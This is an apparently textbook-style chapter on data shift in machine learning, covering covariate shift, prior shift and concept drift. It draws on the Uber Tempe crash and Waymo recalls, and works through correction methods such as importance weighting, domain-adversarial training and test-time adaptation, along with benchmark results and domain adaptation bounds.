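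Once a filter catches all the spam seen so far, spammers have a strong motive to write messages unlike any in the training data. If people would still recognise the new messages as spam, this is covariate shift. If the spammers copy the wording of genuine messages so closely that the same text is now more often spam, it is concept drift. Either way, test error is an especially poor guide to how the filter will perform in deployment, because spammers are looking for messages it gets wrong.

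### Rare inputs

Some failures occur even when the distribution doesn't change. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual event on the road, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on any trip, and engineers collect data from a million independent trips. Each kind has a 37% chance of never appearing in the data, so about 368 kinds will be missing. Together, the missing kinds have a probability of 0.037% per trip. Even if the system mishandled them all, its error rate would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points, too little to detect with an ordinary test set. But a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day would encounter one of these missing kinds about 37 times a day.

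The IID assumption holds in this example. It supports a guarantee about the average error, which can be very low even when almost all the errors fall on inputs that no one collected. If any of the missing events needs its own label, the closed-world assumption has failed.

### What the designers left out

More data would eventually supply examples of rare events, but a system also needs some way to represent them. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) distinguishes the known universe, everything the designers know about, from the modelled universe, everything the system's classes and features can represent. An unbounded space of further possibilities lies outside both. Designers usually make a classifier's modelled universe just large enough for the task, so it omits some things they knew about as well as things nobody could have listed, such as COVID-19 in a collection of chest X-rays from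 2018.

Dietterich's example of a deliberate omission is a classifier for insects and other small stream animals, whose mix of species gives clues to water pollution. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and the classifier identified about 90% of specimens correctly. The entomologists knew that more kinds existed. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect and the world about 76,000, and a net dragged through a stream also picks up leaves and rubbish. In 2011 the team estimated how well the system could reject anything outside the 54 groups. When set so that the two error rates were equal, it accepted 20% of the new kinds and rejected 20% of the known ones. Dietterich concludes that the classifier is unusable until someone solves this problem.

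An omission of this sort contributed to a death in March 2018, when an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had computed. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and it used the label to predict the object's path. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

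| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
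| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Every time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. By the time it located her in the car's path, she was about 22 metres away, and the car needed at least 27 metres to stop at the software's braking limit. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

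According to the NTSB's account, the software had a "pedestrian" class but never applied it to her. It also had a label for unknown objects and used it repeatedly, so this was not a closed-world classifier forcing a new class into a wrong label. The harm came about because the software in practice treated unknown objects as not going anywhere. The board also found that the system had no "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) quoted it. The software could assign a goal to a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only if it kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to measure her movement. In Dietterich's terms, jaywalking belonged to the known universe, since the city had put up four signs there to forbid it, but it was barely in the modelled one.

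In addition to the perception failure, the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB found that Uber's poor safety culture and weak oversight of its drivers had contributed to her distraction. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

### Robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

Recent cases come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers 3,871 vehicles. It describes six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. By 29 June Waymo had updated the software on every affected car to recognise such zones better and slow down in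 them.

The incidents continued. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective action.

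It is harder to say which assumption failed. In its July filing, Waymo attributes the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" to failing to recognise the construction zone. Poor recognition could well be due to data shift or a shortage of rare examples, since roadworks vary greatly in layout. Wrong priorities would be a fault in the driving policy, which could occur even with perfect recognition. Waymo does not describe the training data in the filing, so attributing the failure to data shift is an inference. We also cannot tell whether the June update reduced the problem, because we do not have the number of miles driven for either set of incidents.

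An earlier recall had a different cause. From September 2025, some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus moved off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software began to classify the cars as blocking the bus, and an older feature then moved them out of its way. School buses had not changed, but the older feature was now receiving predictions unlike those it had received before. An engineer can therefore cause data shift inside a system by replacing one part of it.

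Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked, noting that most of the reported incidents happened after the installation was complete. This suggests that the faulty release was not the whole explanation, though the evidence is weaker because the period after the fix was several times longer than the period before it.

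### When is a closed world good enough?

Not every classifier needs a way to handle new classes. In a factory that uses a camera to check bottle caps, the manufacturer decides which caps go on the line, and the camera and lamps are bolted in place. Nobody is disguising cracked caps to get them past the camera, and the result for one cap has no effect on the next. Staff can also check a sample every week and count the errors, so they will notice if the model becomes less accurate. Such a setting is closed enough for most purposes, unless the factory changes supplier or a worn machine produces a new kind of fault.

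The closed-world approach also saves inspection work in such a factory. Suppose one cap in 10,000 has a new kind of fault, and the factory adds a detector with the 20% error rates of Dietterich's insect system. Out of 100,000 caps, it would catch eight of the ten new faults and wrongly reject about 20,000 familiar caps, which someone would have to inspect. Even a detector with a 1% false-rejection rate would wrongly reject about 1,000. In a stream sample, where a large share of the specimens may belong to unlisted groups, the same detector could be worth having.

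A classifier can fail in deployment even when its labels cover every possible input. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a cat door whose built-in classifier is trained on pictures of cats and dogs and never updated after installation. The labels "cat" and "not a cat" cover every visitor, but a raccoon is unlike anything in the training data, and the door may well let it in.

Operators can make a setting more closed by withdrawing from the parts they can't handle. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane. NHTSA recorded that, while working on a remedy, Waymo further restricted operations in bad weather and updated its maps. Waymo responded to the closed-lane incidents by no longer using freeways. Such limits work best when the operator can tell that a car is about to cross them, which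 is easier for a freeway than for a flood.

Limiting where a system runs doesn't control what it encounters there. Uber's software worked only on mapped routes. In Tempe, it was limited to an 11.2-mile loop with no highways, at speeds up to 45 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or snow. NTSB investigators later had the city count pedestrians on a 500-foot stretch of road around the crash site that has no sidewalk. The city counted 66 in 24 hours, although a nearby concert probably raised the number.

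### What regulators ask

If designers can't check their assumptions beforehand, someone has to check them during use. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a system for reporting problems found after a product goes on sale. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI for heart ultrasound, describes this system as one way to track a model's performance and says regulators stress continuous monitoring. But the review also cites a study by Dolin and colleagues in which only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with a plan for surveillance after deployment. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that few rules require it.

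Incident reports are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy because they depend on someone noticing an error and attributing it to the model. That is unlikely when a sepsis model gives no alert for a patient who then deteriorates. A driverless car in a closed lane is much easier to notice, which may be one reason oversight of robotaxis has moved faster, with two recalls and a state ban within six months.

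Vehicle regulators also mostly act after something has gone wrong. In 2019, when safety self-assessments were voluntary, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require one from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads and evaluate the reports continuously. In its query about school buses, NHTSA goes further than it does in a usual recall by asking whether a software fix still works a year later, on roads and in situations that its developers may not have tested.

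## How can a learner correct for shifted data, and how well does it work?

Monitoring can show that a classifier has become less accurate, but the correction depends on what changed. Under covariate shift and prior shift, the old labels are still right, so unlabelled data from deployment can be enough to adjust the classifier. Under concept drift, some of the old labels are wrong, so someone has to supply new ones. Because engineers often don't know which shift they face, many newer methods are designed to make a network less sensitive to change in general.

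### Covariate shift: weighting the examples

Suppose a camera-trap classifier gets 30% of night pictures and 10% of day pictures wrong. Half of the training pictures were taken at night, so its error under the training distribution P is 20%. If 90% of the pictures in use are night pictures, its error under the deployment distribution Q is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%. Only the mix of pictures has changed, and the error on each kind is the same because covariate shift does not change P(y ∣ x). We can therefore get the 28% from the old labelled pictures by counting each night picture 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and each day picture 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times.

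The general method is called importance weighting. Let e(x) be the probability that the classifier gets input x wrong. Multiplying and dividing by P(x) gives

error under Q = Σ Q(x) e(x) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with each example weighted by Q(x)/P(x). A learner that minimises this weighted error on its training examples therefore minimises the error it will have in use.

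Nobody knows P(x) or Q(x) for photographs, but their ratio is easier to estimate than either one. Dive into Deep Learning describes a method that needs no labels from deployment. The learner mixes equal numbers of training and deployment inputs and trains a second classifier to predict which set each input came from. If the classifier gives an input a 75% probability of coming from deployment, that input's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. If it can't distinguish the two sets, every weight is about 1 and there is no covariate shift to correct. The book also suggests capping the weights at a constant.

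The weights are capped because large weights make the result unstable. Suppose only 1% of 10,000 training pictures were taken at night, compared with 90% of the pictures in use. Each of the 100 night pictures then has a weight of 90, and each day picture a weight of about 0.1. The night pictures carry 90% of the total weight, so a few unusual ones can determine what the classifier learns. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, measures how much information is lost. Here it is about 123, so the 10,000 weighted pictures give about as much information as 123 unweighted ones. Capping the weights at 10 raises the figure to about 396, but the night pictures then carry only half the total weight, so the classifier is trained for a distribution that is 50% night instead of 90%.

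If training had included no night pictures, their weight would be infinite and there would be no example to apply it to. Importance weighting therefore requires overlap, which means every input that can occur in use also had some chance of occurring in training. The blood-test start-up in the previous section lacked overlap because its data contained no healthy older men.

Even when the distributions overlap, weighting helps only if the model must fit some examples less well to fit others better. If a straight-line classifier can't fit both day and night pictures well, weighting can make it fit the ones that matter more, while a flexible classifier may fit both without weights. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) found this pattern when they compared 20 adaptation methods in *SKADA-Bench*. Under simulated covariate shift, a flexible classifier was 88% accurate without correction, between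 85% and 89% accurate with the seven reweighting methods, and 92% accurate when trained on labelled deployment data. Reweighting helped significantly when they used a linear classifier instead.

Lalou and colleagues also tested the methods on 51 real shifts from eight datasets of images, text, tables and brain signals. One reweighting method, KLIEP, averages 65% accuracy over the eight datasets, the same as no correction, while training on deployment labels averages 87%. The researchers suspect that the cause is a lack of overlap, especially in the image datasets, and report that tuning often settled on nearly equal weights. Such weights make most reweighting fairly harmless, but one method, which assumes bell-shaped data, cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 54% to 11%.

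### Prior shift: counting the classes

Prior shift is a natural assumption when the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. An epidemic makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms. Prior shift is easier to correct for than covariate shift, because the learner only has to estimate one frequency per class instead of a ratio for every possible input.

Take a classifier that flags coyotes and was trained on equal numbers of coyotes and deer. On test pictures it flags 90% of the coyotes and wrongly flags 10% of the deer. In use it flags 14% of all pictures. If p is the share of coyotes in use, the flagged pictures are 90% of the coyotes plus 10% of the deer:

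0.14 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

The solution is p = 5%, and finding it requires no labels for the new pictures. The estimate works because prior shift leaves the 90% and the 10% unchanged.

The class weights are the new frequencies divided by the old ones, 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for coyotes and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for deer. A learner can retrain with these weights or just correct the classifier's output. Suppose the classifier gives a picture a 0.80 probability of showing a coyote. Multiplying each class's probability by its weight gives 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08 for coyote and 0.20 × 1.9 = 0.38 for deer, and rescaling these to add up to one leaves coyote with 0.08/0.46, or about 0.17. After the correction, coyote is more likely than deer only if the classifier's original probability for coyote was above 0.95.

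With more than two classes, the single equation becomes a system with one equation for each class the classifier can predict. The coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to members of each class. This works only if the classifier is reasonably good. In the coyote example, solving for p means dividing by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the estimate by 1.25 points. If the classifier flagged 55% of coyotes and 45% of deer, the divisor would be 0.1, and the same error would shift the estimate by 10 points.

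Now suppose wolves move into the area and make up 10% of the pictures. The classifier has no label for wolves and always flags them as coyotes. The other 90% have the same mix as before, so coyotes make up 4.5% of all pictures, and the flagged share is 0.9 × 14% + 10% = 22.6%. The same equation then gives p = 15.75%, three and a half times the true share. The class weights become 0.315 and 1.685, and the picture with a score of 0.80 gets a corrected probability of 0.43 instead of 0.17.

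A learner can't detect the mistake from this flagged share, because a stream with 15.75% coyotes and no wolves would also produce 22.6%. A low flagged share can sometimes reveal an error. If the new animals made up 30% of the pictures and were never flagged, the flagged share would be 9.8% and the estimate would be slightly negative. A negative share is impossible, so some assumption must be wrong. Dive into Deep Learning lists the absence of new classes among the method's conditions, so the correction depends on the closed-world assumption as well as on prior shift. Adapting to shift while new classes are arriving is harder, and a later section covers it.

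### Concept drift: detecting it and retraining

Concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged, as when the coyotes and deer swapped habits in the earlier example. The weighting recipe's second classifier would then show no shift, so detecting the drift requires fresh labels.

The Hoeffding bound from the first section helps determine how many pictures to label. Suppose a classifier had a test error of 8%, which we treat as exact, and staff label 500 randomly chosen pictures a week. The margin for 500 examples is 6.1 percentage points, so chance alone would rarely produce a weekly error above 14.1%. But 52 checks a year, each with up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, could produce two or three false alarms. Limiting the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5% widens the margin to 8.7 points. Pooling four weeks of labels narrows the margin for a single check to 3.0 points, but the alarm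 may come weeks after the drift began.

A common design sets two thresholds for the error. When the error passes the lower one, the system starts saving recent labelled examples. If the error then passes the upper one, engineers retrain on the saved examples, but if it falls back, they discard them. The labels have to come from a random sample of the inputs, because staff who check only the pictures flagged as coyotes will never find the coyotes the classifier missed.

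According to Dive into Deep Learning, there is little alternative to collecting new labels and training from scratch after an abrupt change, such as a switch from sorting cats and dogs to sorting white and black animals. Most drift is slower, as when lenses wear or old products gradually lose sales to new ones, and training the existing network for a few more steps on recent data can be enough. The choice of how much recent data to use is a compromise, because a short window gives few examples and a long one includes outdated labels. Vela and colleagues found that some models deteriorate suddenly, so a fixed schedule can also miss the right time to retrain.

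### Making the features match

The early layers of a neural network turn a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer classifies the picture from them. Domain-invariant training adjusts the early layers until the features have the same distribution in training and in deployment. (A "domain" is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one camera.) The aim is for a last layer that works on the training features to work on the deployment features too. The learner needs labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data.

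Several methods make the distributions match. CORAL ("correlation alignment") makes the variances and correlations of the features agree between training and deployment. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has a second classifier, which is trained to predict from the features whether a picture came from training or deployment. DANN reverses the sign of the training signal that passes from this classifier back to the early layers, so those layers learn features that make the two sources harder to tell apart. Importance weighting uses the same kind of classifier, but to measure the difference between the two sets rather than to remove it.

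Matching features can fail when class frequencies differ between training and use. Suppose half the training pictures show coyotes but only 10% of those in use do, and the features have the same distribution in both sets. A classifier that is always right on the training pictures calls half of them coyotes. It therefore also calls half of the pictures in use coyotes, so at least 40% of its answers there are wrong. Zhao, Combes and colleagues proved a general trade-off of this kind in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019). They also constructed a case where a classifier fails despite matching features and a low training error, because the features of each class have changed. For example, the overall distributions can match even if deer in use have the features that coyotes had in training.

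The simulations in SKADA-Bench show the same weakness. Some methods keep the same features and move the training examples onto the deployment ones. One such method raised accuracy from 66% to 82% when the look of each class had changed, which was as high as training on deployment labels, but it lowered accuracy from 85% to 57% when only the class frequencies had changed.

Correcting for shift raises further problems in systems that locate objects as well as name them. In their survey of these systems, *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) warn that strong alignment can erase information the task needs. For instance, aligning whole images often makes objects and background more alike. Many of these systems first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. If the first stage proposes no region around a pedestrian in fog, adjusting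 the second stage cannot recover the pedestrian.

On the real datasets in SKADA-Bench, the most reliable methods were simple ones that shift, stretch or rotate the data. Linear optimal transport, which had the best average rank among these, reached a mean accuracy of 71% over the eight datasets. This closed about a quarter of the gap between no correction (65%) and training on deployment labels (87%). Deep methods did better on images and worse elsewhere. One of them, DANN, raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 85% to 90% but lowered it on brain signals from 54% to 41%.

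Part of the difficulty is that, without deployment labels, an engineer can't check which settings of a method work. Lalou and colleagues tested several substitutes for that check. Three of them, including one that gives confident predictions a higher score, had almost no correlation with real accuracy (0.06 or less). The best had a correlation of 0.71. It adapts the model to the deployment data, uses the predicted labels there to adapt back to the training data, and counts how many of the original training labels it recovers. Even with this substitute, some methods lost up to 10% of accuracy compared with tuning on real labels. Lalou and colleagues suggest that this may be why people rarely use adaptation methods in practice.

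### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation changes the model as the unlabelled inputs arrive, without going back to the training data. The usual objective is to reduce the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability the classifier gives to class c. For two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 prediction 0.33. Minimising entropy makes the classifier surer of whatever it already leans towards. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) gives the usual justification, which is that many shifts mostly lower a classifier's confidence without changing the class it predicts.

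The best-known method, TENT, changes only a small part of the network. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each feature, divide by a standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and offset. The mean and standard deviation normally come from the training data, so in fog they no longer fit the inputs. TENT recomputes them from each new batch of inputs, then adjusts the scale and offset by one step in the direction that lowers the average entropy.

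Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested TENT on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small pictures in ten classes with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. At the highest severity, TENT raised accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%. It raised average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points from 73.5%, but recomputing the means and standard deviations alone gained 12.2 points, so entropy minimisation contributed only about one point.

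Adaptation made the model worse in 6 or 7 of the 75 combinations of damage and severity, depending on the method, though the averages don't show this. Nearly all of these were mild changes of brightness, fog or contrast, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate and there was almost no shift to correct. An operator who doesn't know how severe the shift is therefore can't assume that adapting is safe.

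Entropy minimisation has a worse failure, because a classifier that labels every picture "coyote" with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) traces this collapse to a shift that makes the features of two classes overlap. The network starts to predict one of the two more often, and each further step strengthens that bias until it predicts a single class for everything. The proposed fix balances how much each predicted class contributes to the update, but it can fail when the class frequencies have also changed or the batches are very small.

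Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse in a stream of 256 batches, but their classes were balanced and each type of damage lasted for many batches. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) describes harder streams, in which different shifts mix, pictures arrive one at a time or one class dominates. Some networks normalise each picture separately and so don't depend on the batch, but entropy minimisation tends to make those networks collapse. A common safeguard is to skip inputs whose predictions are very uncertain, but this can leave very little adaptation. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, a method with such filters differed from plain recomputation by only 0.09 points on average. WISE-ATTA instead asks people to label a small number of inputs during use.

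The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) notes that the standard benchmarks present the types of damage in a predictable order, which methods implicitly exploit, and that the scores measure performance under controlled covariate shift. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work in deployment. Entropy minimisation is also a closed-world method, because it pushes every input towards a known class.

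### Accuracy on the line

Other researchers tested how ordinary models cope with real shifts. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet, the standard collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but existing models still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. The models that did best on the old test set generally did best on the new one, too. In 2021 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues released WILDS, ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. For example, iWildCam tests animal classifiers on new camera traps, and FMoW has satellite images from different years and regions.

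*Accuracy on the Line* then reported a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data, across many models and several datasets, including these two. If this correlation always held, engineers could ignore the shift when choosing a model and pick the one with the best ordinary test score.

The pattern also lets an engineer estimate accuracy on shifted data without labels for that data. Two models' agreement rate is the share of inputs to which they give the same label, so measuring it requires no correct answers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when agreement rates on familiar and shifted data lie on a line, accuracy lies on nearly the same line. An engineer can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates of many pairs of models and use it to convert a model's ordinary test accuracy into an estimate for the shifted data.

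Whether models with higher ordinary accuracy also do better on shifted data depends on the shift. A classifier that recognises coyotes partly by desert scrub gains accuracy at desert cameras and loses it at forest ones. A link like this between background and label is called a spurious correlation when it holds in training but not in use. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious correlations, and found that most leading benchmarks don't meet those conditions. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the shifted test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of pictures on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They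 found coherent groups of this kind, sometimes making up more than half of a test set. Groups that large are hard to dismiss, but the search deliberately looked for exceptions, so it doesn't show how often a user would meet one.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for estimating accuracy without labels and found that they, too, failed on datasets in which subgroups had strong spurious correlations. In the same study, they did not fail on another dataset divided into subgroups without such correlations.

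### Do the special methods beat ordinary training?

Domain generalisation has a harder aim than adaptation. The learner has labelled data from several domains, such as ten cameras, and has to work in an eleventh where it has no data. The obvious baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the data and minimises the average error. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with specialised algorithms on seven datasets under equal conditions. Carefully implemented ERM matched the best results on all of them. Much of the apparent progress had come from differences in datasets, networks and tuning.

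Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, made the same comparison for models that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 combinations of training and test domains. In judging the sentiment of recorded speech, the best of eight specialised methods was 66.6% accurate and ERM 65.6%. In diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, the best reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. Dong and colleagues call the improvements marginal overall, which understates the eight-point gain on motors. Their stronger finding is that the ranking of methods changes from task to task. The method that did best at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound came last on motors, below ERM. A model trained on the deployment domain itself diagnosed 99.9% of the motor faults correctly, so most of the gap between ERM and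 that model remained even with the best method.

Results on two WILDS datasets are just as mixed. Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Needs Labels?*, started all but one method from DINOv3, a network already trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. The iWildCam score below is F1 averaged over species, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of animals found. The FMoW score is accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy.

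| Method | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training from scratch | 10.1 | 24.3 |
| Ordinary training of the whole pretrained network | 43.4 | 40.5 |
| DANN | 38.5 | 46.2 |
| CORAL | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Pretrained network left unchanged, with a small classifier on top | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| FINO, the method Gardès and colleagues propose | 52.9 | 53.3 |

DANN and CORAL scored more than five points higher than ordinary training on the satellite images but about five points lower on the animal images. On both datasets, leaving the pretrained network unchanged worked better than retraining all of it. Retraining on labels from a few hundred cameras can evidently overwrite features that would be useful at a new camera.

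FINO continues the pretraining on images from the new field, without class labels, and guides it with facts recorded alongside each image. For the camera traps, it uses DANN's sign reversal to suppress time of day. For the satellite images, it suppresses the year and encourages features that reflect location. Adding class labels to the guidance lowered the satellite score from 53.3 to 51.0. Someone still has to choose which facts to suppress. When the researchers encouraged features that reflect all 13 available facts about the satellite images, the gain over unguided pretraining disappeared.

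### Does larger pretraining narrow the gap?

The first two rows of the table suggest that pretraining matters more than any of the corrections. It raised the iWildCam score of ordinary training from 10.1 to 43.4, and no correction changed the score nearly as much. Unlike weighting, pretraining helps by making the training data so broad that more of what the model encounters in use is already familiar.

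If so, the benefit should be smaller for pictures that the pretraining covered poorly. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested this with a version of CLIP, a model that learns from web images and their captions to give a picture and its matching text similar features. Before any further training, they measured how close each test picture's features were to those of its correct label's text. They split five standard datasets into well-matched and poorly matched pictures, trained CLIP further with various methods, and tested each method on domains left out of its training.

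The best single method was 84.7% accurate on the well-matched pictures and 57.1% on the others. ERM scored 71.1% and 47.0%, and CORAL scored slightly less than ERM on both. Some of the drop is because the other pictures are harder, since a model trained on the test domains also fell from 91.0% to 75.8%. But the gap between that model and the best method tripled, from 6 points to 19. Unlike in the 2020 comparison, some specialised methods clearly beat ERM. Most of these keep the network close to its pretrained state or average its weights over the course of training, so they mainly preserve what it learned in pretraining. CLIP with no further training scored 79.0% on the well-matched pictures, which also beat ERM.

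Of the five datasets, the gap is widest on the camera-trap pictures that Beery and colleagues published in 2018. On the poorly matched pictures, no method or combination of methods exceeded 25%, while the model that had trained on the same cameras reached 83%. The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) puts the accuracy of fully retrained models at only about 60% on large shifts. Adaptation can still improve a pretrained model. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) proposes a method that combines CLIP with a task-specific model and unlabelled deployment data, and it beat plain CLIP on every task in the paper.

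The choice of pretrained model can matter more than the choice of correction. Gardès and colleagues repeated their test with SigLIP2, a network of the same type and similar size, trained on images with text. Left unchanged, SigLIP2 scored 11.3 on iWildCam, while DINOv3 scored 51.4. FINO raised SigLIP2's score to only 21.4. An engineer who knew only that both networks were trained on huge image collections could not have predicted this difference, and would have needed labelled pictures from new cameras to discover it.

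## When can success under data shift be guaranteed?

Without deployment labels, engineers using the methods of the previous section can't tell beforehand whether a correction will raise or lower accuracy. Learning theorists have worked out what engineers would have to assume to be sure. A guarantee has to limit Δ, the drop in performance from the training distribution P to the deployment distribution Q.

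Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed the best-known limit from 2006 onwards, and Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, set it out alongside later variants. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, it reads

error under Q ≤ error under P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

and holds for every classifier in a chosen family, such as the straight lines in a plane.

### The three terms

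An ordinary test set gives an estimate of the error under P.

The distance d(P, Q) compares the training inputs with the deployment inputs. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some region, which contains some share of each set of inputs. The distance is twice the largest gap between those two shares, over all pairs of classifiers. Estimating it requires no labels but many inputs. When the classifiers are lines in a plane and there are 10,000 inputs from each distribution, the survey's version allows about 0.3 for sampling error at 95% confidence, which is larger than most of the errors one would want to bound.

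The last term, λ, depends on the labels. It is the smallest sum of error under P and error under Q that any single classifier in the family achieves. A small λ therefore means that some classifier in the family does well on both distributions.

The proof is short. Let f be the classifier in use and f* the one that achieves λ.

1. Whenever f errs on a deployment input, either f* errs too or the two disagree. The error of f under Q is therefore at most the error of f* under Q plus the rate at which they disagree there.
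2. By the definition of the distance, they disagree at most ½ d more often under Q than under P.
3. Under P, they can disagree only where at least one of them errs, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors.

Adding these up gives the bound. Suppose f gets 8% of pictures wrong at familiar cameras, the distance is 0.10, and another classifier gets 1% wrong at familiar cameras and 2% at new ones. Then f gets at most 8 + 5 + 3 = 16% wrong at the new cameras.

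In practice, nobody can measure the 2%, or λ as a whole, without labelled pictures from the new cameras. In the previous section's example of matched features, the first two terms are zero and the error in use is at least 40%, so λ is also at least 40%. A new class also raises λ. If wolves make up 10% of the deployment pictures and no classifier in the family has a label for them, λ is at least 10%.

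### Why a fixed labelling rule does not help

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that assuming covariate shift, where the labelling rule stays fixed, cannot replace either a small distance or a small λ. This holds for any learning algorithm, with any number of labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs.

Their Example 6 shows why. Take N = 100 training points and 100 deployment points that alternate along a line, starting with a deployment point. Every training point is labeled 0 and every deployment point is labeled 1. The family consists of thresholds, which assign 1 to every point left of a cut and 0 to the rest.

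Two thresholds disagree only on the stretch between their cuts. Because the points alternate, any stretch holds at most one more point of one kind than of the other, so the largest gap between the fractions of each kind in a stretch is 1/N. The distance is twice that gap, 2/N = 0.02, which means the inputs have barely changed by this measure.

No threshold does well on both sets, however. A cut with k deployment points to its left has at least k − 1 training points to its left as well. It gets the other N − k deployment points wrong and at least k − 1 training points, which makes N − 1 errors in all. Dividing by N gives λ = 1 − 1/N = 0.99. (The paper states both constants loosely, in terms of the spacing between points. The values here follow from its definitions, and the conclusion is the same.)

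The threshold that labels everything 0 makes no training errors and gets every deployment point wrong. The bound gives 0 + 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, which equals the actual deployment error, so the bound can't be tightened in general.

This example satisfies covariate shift, since no point changes its label. But the assumption restricts only inputs that can occur in both distributions, and here there are none. In a second possible world, the deployment points have the label 0 instead. The training examples and the unlabelled deployment points are the same in both worlds, so a learner has to give the same answers in both. Every answer that is right in one world is wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to 100%. Whatever the algorithm, in at least one of the worlds it has at least a 50% chance of getting half or more of the deployment points wrong.

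Requiring the training and deployment distributions to overlap, as importance weighting does, is not enough to guarantee success. Ben-David and colleagues note that learning can still fail if the deployment points have a very small probability in training. If their combined probability were one in a million, a sample of 10,000 training examples would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them. They add that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the training and deployment samples. This is true of photographs, so almost any set of labels for two collections of photographs is consistent with covariate shift.

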